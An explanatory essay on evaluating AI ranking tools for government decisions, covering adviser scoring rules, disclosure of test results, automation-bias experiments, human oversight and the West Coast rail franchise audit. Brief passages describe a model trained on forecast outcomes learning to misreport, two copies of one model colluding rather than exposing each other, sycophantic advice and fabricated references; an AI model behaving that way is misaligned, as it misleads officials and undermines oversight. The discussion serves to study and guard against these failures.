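Competition between advisers may be a more practical fix. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each adviser is scored against a rival, so one gains only what the other loses. Suppose two advisers hold the same beliefs and the official averages their forecasts before choosing. If one claims 0.05 for A and the other honestly says 0.6, the average is 0.325, which still beats B. She chooses A, and the liar scores about 0.30 less than the honest rival. If both lie, she chooses B and neither gains on the other, so either would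 do better by telling the truth. This method needs no random choice, but the advisers must compete. Two copies of one model, trained to improve their joint result, would not be rewarded for exposing each other.

All these rewards assume that the adviser doesn't care which option wins, but a company that sells both ranking software and flood barriers has a stake in the result. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with such advisers. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the remedy is to compensate them for what they lose when the official picks an option they like less. Few governments would want to justify that payment publicly, and it is probably simpler not to buy the software from a company that sells flood barriers.

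These results concern incentives and are not evidence that any deployed ranking tool misreports. A language model is not paid for its forecasts, but the problem could still arise if developers trained it on how accurate its forecasts were for the options officials chose. Training would then favour whatever reduced the error, whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive.

Procurement can go wrong in a similar way even if every tool reports its actual estimates. Suppose one department uses a tool that finds promising but uncertain options like A, and another uses one that finds only options that are almost sure to fail, like B. The first tool's average squared error will be about 0.24 and the second's about 0.09, so a buyer who compares these records will choose the second tool. To avoid this, the buyer can test both tools on the same questions about events that neither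 department's decisions affect, and look separately at how well the chosen options turned out.

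## What should an official be told about how a ranking was tested?

A buyer can ask for a tool's test records, but the official who later receives a ranking may see only the list. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what senior British officials want to know before they act on a result from AI. Two intelligence bodies commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI: GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence from all sources for decision-makers.

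### Sixteen officials and an imaginary classifier

The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. In January 2024 they also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional election security problem. The evidence included made-up output from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

The officials examined this evidence much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. A few asked about the classifier's record and how its developers had trained and tested it. All were uncomfortable with an uninterpretable model and wanted corroboration from evidence that people could interpret.

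In general, the officials trusted AI more to detect events than to establish what had caused them. They would let it prompt an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on its output alone. Option rankings are closer to the causal findings they trusted less, because ranking evacuation above sandbags means predicting what each would cause. By these officials' standard, the governor should ask for more corroboration of a ranking than of an alert that the river is rising.

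The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew most about AI led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide. More technical detail would probably have made this worse, but a plain account of whether the classifier worked might have helped. Hughes and colleagues recommend short, optional briefings by experts just before high-stakes meetings.

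This was a single exercise with only sixteen officials, who may have been more cautious because they knew researchers were watching. They also judged a classifier's output, not a ranked list of options. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar, which may well happen, but familiarity with a tool is poor evidence that it works.

### One rating, and what it can hide

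Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the test results in stages before they reach the minister. The analyst starts with many technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduces them to two: how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been in the past. Those two then become a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps the analyst choose the standard words for probability and confidence used in British assessments. The minister reads those words, and further detail is available on request, for example in a technical annex.

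A single rating can hide the fault that matters most. Suppose a flood-warning tool runs for 1,000 days and the river floods on 30 of them. The tool raises ten alarms, nine of them correct, and misses the other 21 floods. It is right on 978 days, so its accuracy is about 98%. If it performs the same way every year, it is also very consistent. A rating based on accuracy and consistency would be high, although the tool misses 70% of the floods.

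Neither measure would reveal that the best option was missing from the governor's list or that the weights weren't hers.

Intelligence agencies already have trouble with ratings. A paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that confidence levels confuse readers and analysts, partly because organisations define them differently. It also reports that critics think the levels convey false precision. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) examines how the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, grades written analysis. He asks, among other things, whether the marks for separate standards should be combined into an overall score.

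On the other hand, a minister with ten minutes can't study a table of error rates. One CETaS interviewee said that a report that takes skill to interpret "has gone wrong". The British inquiry into Covid-19 heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for a simple gauge of probability that readers of American intelligence can understand. The Defense Intelligence Agency was already looking for one in January 1976, when, according to a CIA history, it tried putting percentages into two of its major product lines.

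Ministers need something short, but it would be better to follow the rating with one sentence that names the most serious known fault, whether or not anybody asks. Giving details only on request mostly helps people who know what to request. The official who felt too ignorant to decide would probably have been among the least likely to ask how many floods the tool had missed. Another reason to keep the rest short is an interviewee's warning that details about a tool can lead decision-makers to give it more weight and disregard other sources.

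The CETaS proposal also relies on an analyst who stands between the model and the minister and is responsible for judging the model's error rates. A minister who asks a chatbot directly has no such analyst.

### Standards written for single claims

Hughes and colleagues addressed their study's first recommendation to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts. The government created the office after the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key assessments before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The study's recommendation was that PHIA issue guidance on communicating uncertainty that comes from AI, including a threshold for when to tell decision-makers that an analyst had used AI. Eleven months later, in March 2025, the government published two documents on its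 standards for analysts. Neither mentions AI, though PHIA may have issued guidance internally.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, a list of seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. For example, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, and "likely" means about 55% to 75%. Analysts use words because a figure such as 55% could look too precise when most judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Each term gives the probability that one statement is true or that one event happens.

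An analyst could apply the Yardstick to each step of a ranking separately, but an official might then see "likely" beside every step of an order that is probably wrong. A ranking of four options contains three claims: the first option is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the fourth. Suppose each claim has a 65% chance of being right, which counts as "likely". If the three are independent, the chance that the whole order is right is $0.65^3$, or about 27%, which counts as "unlikely".

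Which option is better also depends on the weights, so the statement has to include them, as in "with these weights, evacuation is likely to do less harm than opening the gate".

British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They add a written statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. This explanation meets most of the objections to single ratings, but one rating for a whole ranking would still be too crude, because an analyst might have good reason to trust the top of the list and very little reason to trust the rest.

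The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) asks analysts to separate information from assumptions, evaluate differing hypotheses, keep an audit trail and, where appropriate, identify what would change their level of uncertainty. These practices would all be useful in a report on a ranking. However, the hypotheses are competing explanations and forecasts, not competing courses of action. Analysts should also record their methods, but the standards allow rather than require them to mention those methods in the finished product, so its reader might never learn that a ranking tool was used.

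The American equivalent is ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 203*. Under it, analysts should note the causes of uncertainty, explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, as appropriate, identify signs that would make it more or less certain. Like the British standards, the directive is written for individual judgements rather than rankings of options. McMahon (2024), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, called for an update to make clear who owns the analysis when AI contributes to it.

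A separate US directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly answers that question by keeping agency staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Its definition of AI includes systems that formulate options for action, so it covers ranking tools, but mostly not free public chatbots that agencies use unmodified and on public terms. Agencies must inform recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically and make sure their staff can review the results. The watermark doesn't include those results, so recipients learn from it that AI was involved but not how well it performed. A US sourcing standard also covers how analysts cite AI-generated reports, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data,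 AI Services Guidelines*.

For policymakers in general, Fourie and colleagues propose five principles whose initials spell CRAFT:

- Control: the institution chooses its model and data deliberately and remains able to do the work without the model.
- Rigour: staff treat the model's output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
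- Fairness: staff look for people and ideas that the model under-represents and bring them in from other sources.
- Transparency: the institution states where and how it used the model, in more detail as the model's role moves from wording to substance.

Ranking policy options is substantive work, so the last principle would call for fuller disclosure than it would for correcting grammar. But that principle covers the model's role, not its test results. For example, the paper discloses that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, critique key parts and draft the summary table, and that the team verified all the facts. It doesn't disclose how many errors the team had to correct.

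Developers' own documents contain test results. Hughes and colleagues describe model cards, which are standard records of a model's training data, limitations and intended use. Large AI companies also publish longer documents, usually called system cards, which report tests of a model's abilities and risks. These documents are useful evidence about the model, particularly where a company admits a weakness. But they can't include tests of a department's ranking tool, because the department builds it later by adding its own prompts, data, weights and aggregation rule to the model.

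In the Pennsylvania study, Bina and colleagues relied partly on a document of this kind, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which gave the model's accuracy in nine categories of factual question. They acknowledge that none of the nine matches scoring climate policies, but consider it prudent to presume similar performance. They also cite independent tests with worse results. In one, which they consider more similar to their own task, GPT-4 had to find studies for research reviews, and 28.6% of the references it gave were fabricated. A council that had seen only OpenAI's report would have thought too well of the model.

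### A one-page disclosure

None of these standards requires anyone to tell an official how stable a ranking is or what would reverse it. The page below is this reference's own synthesis, based on those standards and the faults described in earlier sections. Nobody has tested whether it would change what officials do. The right-hand column is filled in for the Pennsylvania team's ranking of 13 city climate policies, with "blank" marking details that the paper does not report.

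| What the page should state | Pennsylvania city ranking |
|---|---|
| Who chose the options, criteria and weights | The research team chose all three. It gave its 11 criteria equal weight. |
| Model, version and aggregation rule | GPT-4 and TOPSIS. Exact version: blank. Date of the answers: blank. |
| What the test measured | Agreement between GPT-4's ranking and a human ranking |
| Which cases it used | The 11 policies that appear in both rankings |
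| Which standard it used | Average scores from two or more lab members, mostly students and none of them experts. Agreement between individual scorers: blank. |
| Who ran it | The same research team. Independent tester: blank. |
| All the results | Nearly the same order in the top four and no correlation among the other seven. Variation between repeated runs: blank. |
| Gap between first and second place | Complete streets 0.782, safe streets 0.739 |
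| What would reverse the order | Counting only the two climate criteria puts nature-based solutions first. Smallest change in weights that puts safe streets first: blank. |
| Known failures | GPT-4 fabricated facts and references in other tasks. Failures in this task: blank. |
| What nobody tested | Repeated runs, other wordings, other models, expert scores, and the policies' actual results in cities |

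The line for all the results is included because people tend to report the best one, as with the Air Force's headline figure of 97%. A full list also lets readers judge how much a result means. The two Pennsylvania rankings share two of their bottom four policies, which Bina and colleagues call decent agreement. But when the top four match, two random orders of the remaining seven would share 2.3 of their bottom four on average.

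The gap between first and second place is hard to interpret because the team reported no repeated runs. Complete streets scored 0.043 higher than safe streets on a scale from 0 to 1. If the totals typically change by 0.01 between runs, that is a clear lead, but if they change by 0.1, the two policies are practically tied.

An analyst could supply some of the missing information quickly. Another run takes only 143 prompts, and finding the smallest change in weights takes no new ones, because the team offers its scores and TOPSIS calculation as a spreadsheet. The missing model version is harder to deal with. OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4, so an auditor who ran the prompts again couldn't be sure of testing the same one. The date matters too, because test results become less reliable with age. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse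 over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the data they had learned from.

Evidence from real cities would take years to collect and may never be complete, because no city will try all 13 policies under comparable conditions.

These gaps don't discredit the paper, which Bina and colleagues call exploratory and which includes its prompt template and all three rankings. They would matter much more if a council acted on the ranking as it stands. But Bina and colleagues write that, under extreme time constraints, decision-makers could use models like theirs without substantial revision, as long as people still deliberate over the results. Those officials would have the least time to find out what nobody had tested, so the page should keep its blank lines even if it would look tidier without them.

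A company that sells the tool has an interest in reporting few failures, so someone else should write the lines about testing, or at least check them. The CETaS study found that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems. It recommended a formal accreditation programme for those used in intelligence work, with each organisation also checking whether a system suits a particular problem. The results of those checks could fill much of the page. A named official should then sign the page, in line with the accountability principle in CRAFT.

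An official may read only the first two lines, so the page should open with the result and what would change it. In the previous section's invented table of flood outcomes, evacuating does the least harm if the chance of high water is above 50%, and opening the gate does the least if it is between about 22% and 50%. If the forecast is 60%, the governor's page could begin: "With these weights, evacuation ranks first while high water is likely. Opening the gate overtakes it if the chance falls below 50%." She would then know to ask her hydrologist how sure he is that the chance is above 50%.

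## Do officials catch a bad ranking or follow it?

A governor who has that page may still not call her hydrologist. She may order the evacuation because the software ranked it first, or because she already wanted to. For decades, researchers have studied how people use advice from machines, particularly in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. Fewer experiments involve public officials, and an official reading a ranking has a harder task than most participants had.

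### Following, agreeing and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as when the governor evacuates because the tool recommends it, even though the river gauge is falling. It can also lead them to overlook what the machine doesn't flag. If the tool leaves out the upstream gate, she may never think of it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to limited attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about.

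Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's own views and ignoring it when it doesn't. This can look like healthy independence, because the official sometimes overrules the AI.

Anchoring is the tendency to judge things relative to whatever one sees first. In the best-known demonstration, a number from a rigged wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. In a ranked list, the likely anchor is the top item. The governor may ask what is wrong with evacuation when she should be asking which of the four options is best. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, has a related worry that ministers could become overly attached to superficial talking points from a language model.

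People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. By contrast, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to faults in the automated systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

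If the governor evacuates after the tool ranks evacuation first, any of these biases could explain her choice, or she could have checked the ranking and agreed with it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to know what she would have chosen without the tool and whether the tool was wrong.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that meets both conditions. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

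People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience. But the AI was often right, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and these rates don't measure how often people were misled.

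Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with people of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. The researchers counted errors in the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
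| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of trials where the AI was wrong (adjusted for age, sex and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row, which matters most to an auditor, shows that the cadets gave in to about one in 12 wrong recommendations and the public to nearly one in five.

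Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful. Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis uses 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets had nothing to change in those trials, and much of the reported aversion may be agreement with the AI.

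A different military study did find strong aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). If real commanders react the same way, they would be most sceptical when a mistake would do the most harm, which is partly reassuring, but they would also sometimes dismiss a good warning about civilians.

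The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the comparable members of the public hardly responded to the description. This bears on what officials should be told about testing, because a sentence about it can change what trained people do. In this experiment, the cadets trusted the description even though the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

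### Officials who already have a view

Working officials often have a strong opinion before they receive advice. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. The researchers see a benefit in this, because officers who use their own judgement can correct a faulty recommendation. However, a fair system will do little to correct a biased officer.

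A governor who accepts a ranking only when its top option is the one she already preferred will always end up with that option, so the ranking changes nothing except perhaps how confident she feels.

Other researchers tested both biases with predictions of how well teachers would perform. When other evidence contradicted a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. This selective pattern did not appear when the team repeated the work with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, and that effect could fade.

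### What language models change

Language models could make selective adherence worse, because they tend to give people the agreement they are looking for. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, including dividing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding whether to support a public policy. In all 30 tasks, an ordinary model's advice was significantly more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical. This finding concerns the tone of the advice, which may or may not change a decision. But if police officers follow software that happens to agree with them, a minister may well follow a chatbot that leans towards the view she typed first.

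A language model can also write three fluent, persuasive paragraphs in favour of an option, where a conventional tool might only display a score of 0.78. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such explanations make the advice seem more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

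A minister may also receive the ranking from an adviser who used a model to prepare it. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes a study by the Ontario Securities Commission in which people were most likely to follow financial advice from a human adviser who used AI. They showed no clear preference between advice from a human alone and advice from AI alone. The participants were retail investors rather than ministers, but the result suggests that a trusted civil servant could make a weak ranking more persuasive.

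*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the US Army's staff college used language models to analyse courses of action in wargames, aiming to make the analysis faster, deeper and more rigorous. Even if a model achieves this, an officer could still miss a bad assumption in its analysis.

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They express each result as a standardised difference,

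$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean score with AI} - \text{mean score for comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

with a small correction for small samples. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with $g = -0.23$. In 2026 the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models.

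| Comparison | Older, mostly non-generative AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Human with AI against the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.53 means the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. A value of −0.35 means the average person-AI pair outperforms only about 36% of the results from whichever of the two did better alone. So a governor would probably do better with a decent tool than without one. She might do better still by leaving a decision to the tool or by ignoring it, but she would need to know which to do.

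For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the 420 papers behind the newer figures, and checked only a sample of 30 papers themselves at each stage. The −0.35 is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments also tested the AI alone. The results varied enormously, so the averages can't predict how a particular tool will work in a particular ministry. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies, about different generations of AI, support the same conclusion.

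Of the experiments described here, only the Dutch ones with police officers and civil servants tested serving public employees, as the cadets were still officers in training. None of the experiments asked people to judge a ranked list of policy options. The Air Force's DASH-2 trial gave working battle managers ranked lists of weapons, but its published figures don't show how often they accepted a bad first choice. The OECD's call in *Future directions for BPA* for more behavioural research on civil servants therefore seems justified.

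### How checking can make things worse

Simple arithmetic explains how a person and a tool can do worse together than the tool alone. Suppose that the tool's first choice really is the best option with probability $q$. The official rejects a wrong first choice with probability $c$ and then finds the best option with probability $r$. She also rejects a correct first choice with probability $f$. The chance that she ends up with the best option is

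$$q(1-f) + (1-q)\,c\,r.$$

In a hypothetical case, an AI tool picks the best option 80% of the time. An official catches 40% of its errors, finds the best option in 70% of those cases, and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct choices. She ends up with the best option about 78% of the time (0.72 + 0.056), slightly less often than if she had accepted every choice the tool made. With a tool that is right only 60% of the time, the same rates would raise the result from 60% to about 65%. The 2024 meta-analysis found a similar pattern, in which combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

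An agency has to count the good advice its staff reject as well as the errors they catch.

### Is human oversight a safeguard or an excuse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues against relying on human checks. He writes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. He also argues that requiring the checks creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have questioned, and vendors and policymakers face less accountability for the harm those tools cause.

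A flood agency might buy a ranking tool that nobody has tested properly and assure the legislature that the governor always makes the final decision. If the tool ranks waiting as the best option, she follows it, and people drown, the vendor can point out that she was free to reject the ranking, even though she had only four minutes to decide and no other source of advice.

Oversight that fails in bad conditions may work in better ones. An official reviewing a ranking needs enough time, the skill to judge the options, the authority to reject the whole list, and some basis for judgement that doesn't come from the tool.

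The evidence supports parts of this reply. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice at the harder level, where they had less information. The cadets resisted wrong advice much better than the public did. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. The British officials in the CETaS exercise asked for corroboration before acting, which is easier with time and other sources. The effect of authority is harder to test in a laboratory, where participants don't have to tell a superior that the software is wrong.

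But people doing the aircraft task also had an independent basis for judgement, which officials rarely have. A guide showed what the wings should look like, and the cadets had practised with immediate feedback. They still accepted one wrong recommendation in 12. The governor has no guide to the right order of her options, and she gets feedback only on the one she carries out.

Green's claim that people can't do the checking is too sweeping if it covers every tool and setting, since people sometimes improve the result considerably, particularly when they have relevant knowledge that the tool lacks. But he is right that agencies should have to show that human review works. An agency that counts it as a safeguard should have measured how many bad rankings its reviewers catch in the time they will actually have.

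### Changing the screen and the routine

Asking officials to write down their own order before they see the tool's is sensible and takes little effort. It exposes anchoring, because anyone can compare the two lists with the final decision. It won't prevent automation bias by itself, though. Every participant in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before receiving advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. Because nobody received advice without answering first, the experiments don't measure how much answering first helped. Writing down an order may also make selective adherence worse, if officials become attached to what they wrote.

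For *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned about 4,000 British and American adults to one of four groups: no language model, a model they could open with a click, a model that was easier to access, or an easier-to-access model that encouraged reflection. Participants then faced problems about anchoring, sunk costs and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better. A government could use the same design to measure how ranked lists affect its own officials' decisions.

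Showing the options unranked removes the most obvious anchor. Some option still has to appear first, so the software should shuffle them for each reader. The official then has to compare the options herself, as intended, but with 40 options and ten minutes she may only skim. A reasonable compromise is to show a short unranked list first and reveal the tool's order after she has committed to her own ranking.

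The tool can also present the best case against its first choice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A counterargument from the same language model meets only part of that standard, because the model may repeat the error that produced the ranking. It may also produce weaker criticism of an option that the official has said she likes. An adviser who has separate data and hasn't heard her opinion would be a better critic.

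Explanations are the easiest remedy for software companies to add, but the evidence on them conflicts. They had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers. In the study that Schneier on Security quotes, they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided humans in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation, but they caution that this comparison can't establish cause. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

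These results are compatible if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice, which helps when the advice is right. In the earlier example, suppose an explanation cut wrongful rejections from 10% to 5% but also cut the share of errors caught from 40% to 10%. The governor's overall result would fall only from 77.6% to 77.4%, but she would miss 90% of bad rankings instead of 60%. An explanation is more useful if it includes something she can check, such as the date of the levee map, than if it only gives reasons to evacuate.

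Training looks promising, but the West Point comparison is weak evidence for it. The two surveys were three years apart, the cadets had volunteered, and the public sample came from nine countries. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, knowledge of AI did not predict who made mistakes, so something else about the cadets may explain the gap. A little training might even make officials easier to sway. In the nine-country study, people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed, and a one-hour introduction might bring officials who know almost nothing about AI up to that level. Training on the tool's actual mistakes, with feedback, would probably be more useful than a lecture on how AI works.

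### Planting errors, and keeping the skill

The most direct way to learn whether officials catch bad rankings is to give them some. Airport security services do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. An agency could take a sound ranking, move a clearly inferior option to the top or delete the best one, and see who notices. Deleting an option is especially worth testing because the aircraft experiments couldn't measure what people overlook when the machine raises no alarm.

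The test also needs sound rankings, to show how often officials reject good advice. It needs enough cases to estimate how often officials catch errors. If an official catches eight of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The test should be run in exercises, because a planted error during a real flood could kill someone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of a military targeting aid in its experiment, and an agency could similarly use a copy of its own tool.

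Such exercises are more necessary when the tool is consistently accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has seen 200 good rankings in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

She may also lose the ability to judge it. People learn to rank options by doing it and finding out where they went wrong, and someone who only approves a machine's lists gets little of that practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias discourages active reasoning and checking, which can weaken people's judgement. Short experiments can't measure the full effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages don't show how skills change over time.

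A whole office can lose the knowledge needed to catch a bad ranking. If 20 people with software replace 2,000, as in the Army's targeting demonstration, the agency saves labour but may also lose the people who would have known that a building had become a school. New staff can't replace that knowledge if they have only worked from the software's list.

Pilots practise flying by hand to keep up their skills. Officials could similarly rank the options for some routine decisions without the tool and have experienced colleagues criticise the results. Their office could also repeat the planted-error test every year. If officials catch a smaller share of the errors while the tool stays the same, they are probably losing skill or attention, and the office should rely less on the tool until the share recovers.

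## What should an audit test before a ranking tool is used?

A ranking tool needs testing before officials rely on it, even if they have been trained to catch bad rankings. In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport ranked four bids to run trains on the West Coast Main Line and announced a winner. Seven weeks later it cancelled the competition because officials had misused a financial model in judging the bids. The department used no AI, but an AI ranking tool could fail in most of the same ways.

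### The West Coast franchise

The main account of the competition is the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012). Bidders competed chiefly on price, meaning the present value of the payments they promised the government over more than 13 years. A company could win by promising more than it could afford and then go bust, so the department estimated the risk of each bid and could require the bidder's parent company to commit to a loan. A bidder that couldn't or wouldn't get this commitment was out of the competition.

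The department told bidders it would calculate the size of the loan using its GDP Resilience Model, which ran each bid through 500 economic scenarios. It would raise the loan until the train company failed in an acceptably small share of the scenarios. The internal limit was 4.4%, or 22 scenarios.

Two errors made the loans look too small. One was that officials read the model's results, which were in 2010 prices, as the cash amounts of later years. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £134 million in 2020 cash. This error alone understated the loans by nearly 50%.

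The other error concerned elasticity, which measures how strongly ticket revenue responds to the economy. The model used 1.4, so a 5% fall in GDP would cut revenue by about 6.9%. The guidance to bidders used 1.8, which would cut revenue by about 8.8%. With 1.8 in the model, some loans would have been two to three times what the department asked for. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young estimated that, with the loans the department did ask for, companies could fail in about 30% of the scenarios (150 instead of 22).

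A committee of senior officials then departed from the method and used its own judgement to set the loans. It set £190 million for one bidder, First, and £40 million for another, Virgin, and treated the two inconsistently. A later briefing told the minister that the loans had been calculated to keep the risk of failure at 4.4%. An audit of the model could have caught the two technical errors, but only an audit of how officials used it would have caught the departure from the method. Laidlaw took no view on whether another bidder would otherwise have won.

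Many people had a chance to notice the problem. The analysts had built the model for a different purpose, and they seem to have thought it was someone else's job to check whether its results made sense. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, noted that a higher elasticity would require loans that bidders probably couldn't provide. Interviewees recalled an internal review of the model, but the inquiry found no record of a model audit. The committees that were supposed to challenge one another shared many members. An internal audit completed between May and June found the award committee's controls well established, and the committee set the loans on 27 June.

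Virgin sent ministers a critical report five days before the department announced the winner. A deputy director reviewed it "so that we are in a position to provide assurance to the Minister". A reviewer with that brief is unlikely to find a reason to stop the announcement. On 14 August Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, asked the prime minister for a delay to allow an audit, but the department went ahead with the announcement the next morning.

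The inquiry wasn't fully independent either. Its head, Sam Laidlaw, sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting where a committee approved the tender documents. But Ernst & Young did the modelling, which makes the technical findings more convincing. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), which drew on the same evidence, also lists unclear roles, weak governance and inadequate quality assurance.

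### What the AQuA Book asks for

The two heads of the civil service responded by commissioning a review of the models behind government policy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Business critical models* (2014). Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, led the review, which was published in March 2013 as *Review of quality assurance*. The Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* describes a burst of activity afterwards, in which some departments published lists of their most important models.

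Progress on openness was slower. By January 2022, departments had 962 "business-critical" models on their registers, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), but only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. The auditors sampled 75 models and found no public information about 45 of them, which makes those models hard for outsiders to question.

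The review also led to a guide for analysts on Analytical Quality Assurance (AQuA), first published in 2015. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Its firmest rule is that someone independent of the analyst (the "assurer") must check every piece of analysis. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. The West Coast model failed both tests, since officials misread its units and used it for a job it wasn't built to do.

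In the book's terms, a ranking tool is a prescriptive model because it answers what should be done. If it contains a language model, it is usually also a black box, meaning nobody can easily see or explain how it turns inputs into outputs. For black boxes, the book puts more weight on the design and on subject experts checking the outputs. Analysts should assess the quality of the data, including the data used in any pretrained model. They should test the final model on data not used to build it, consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and plan when to retrain it. A senior approver is responsible for signing off the risks.

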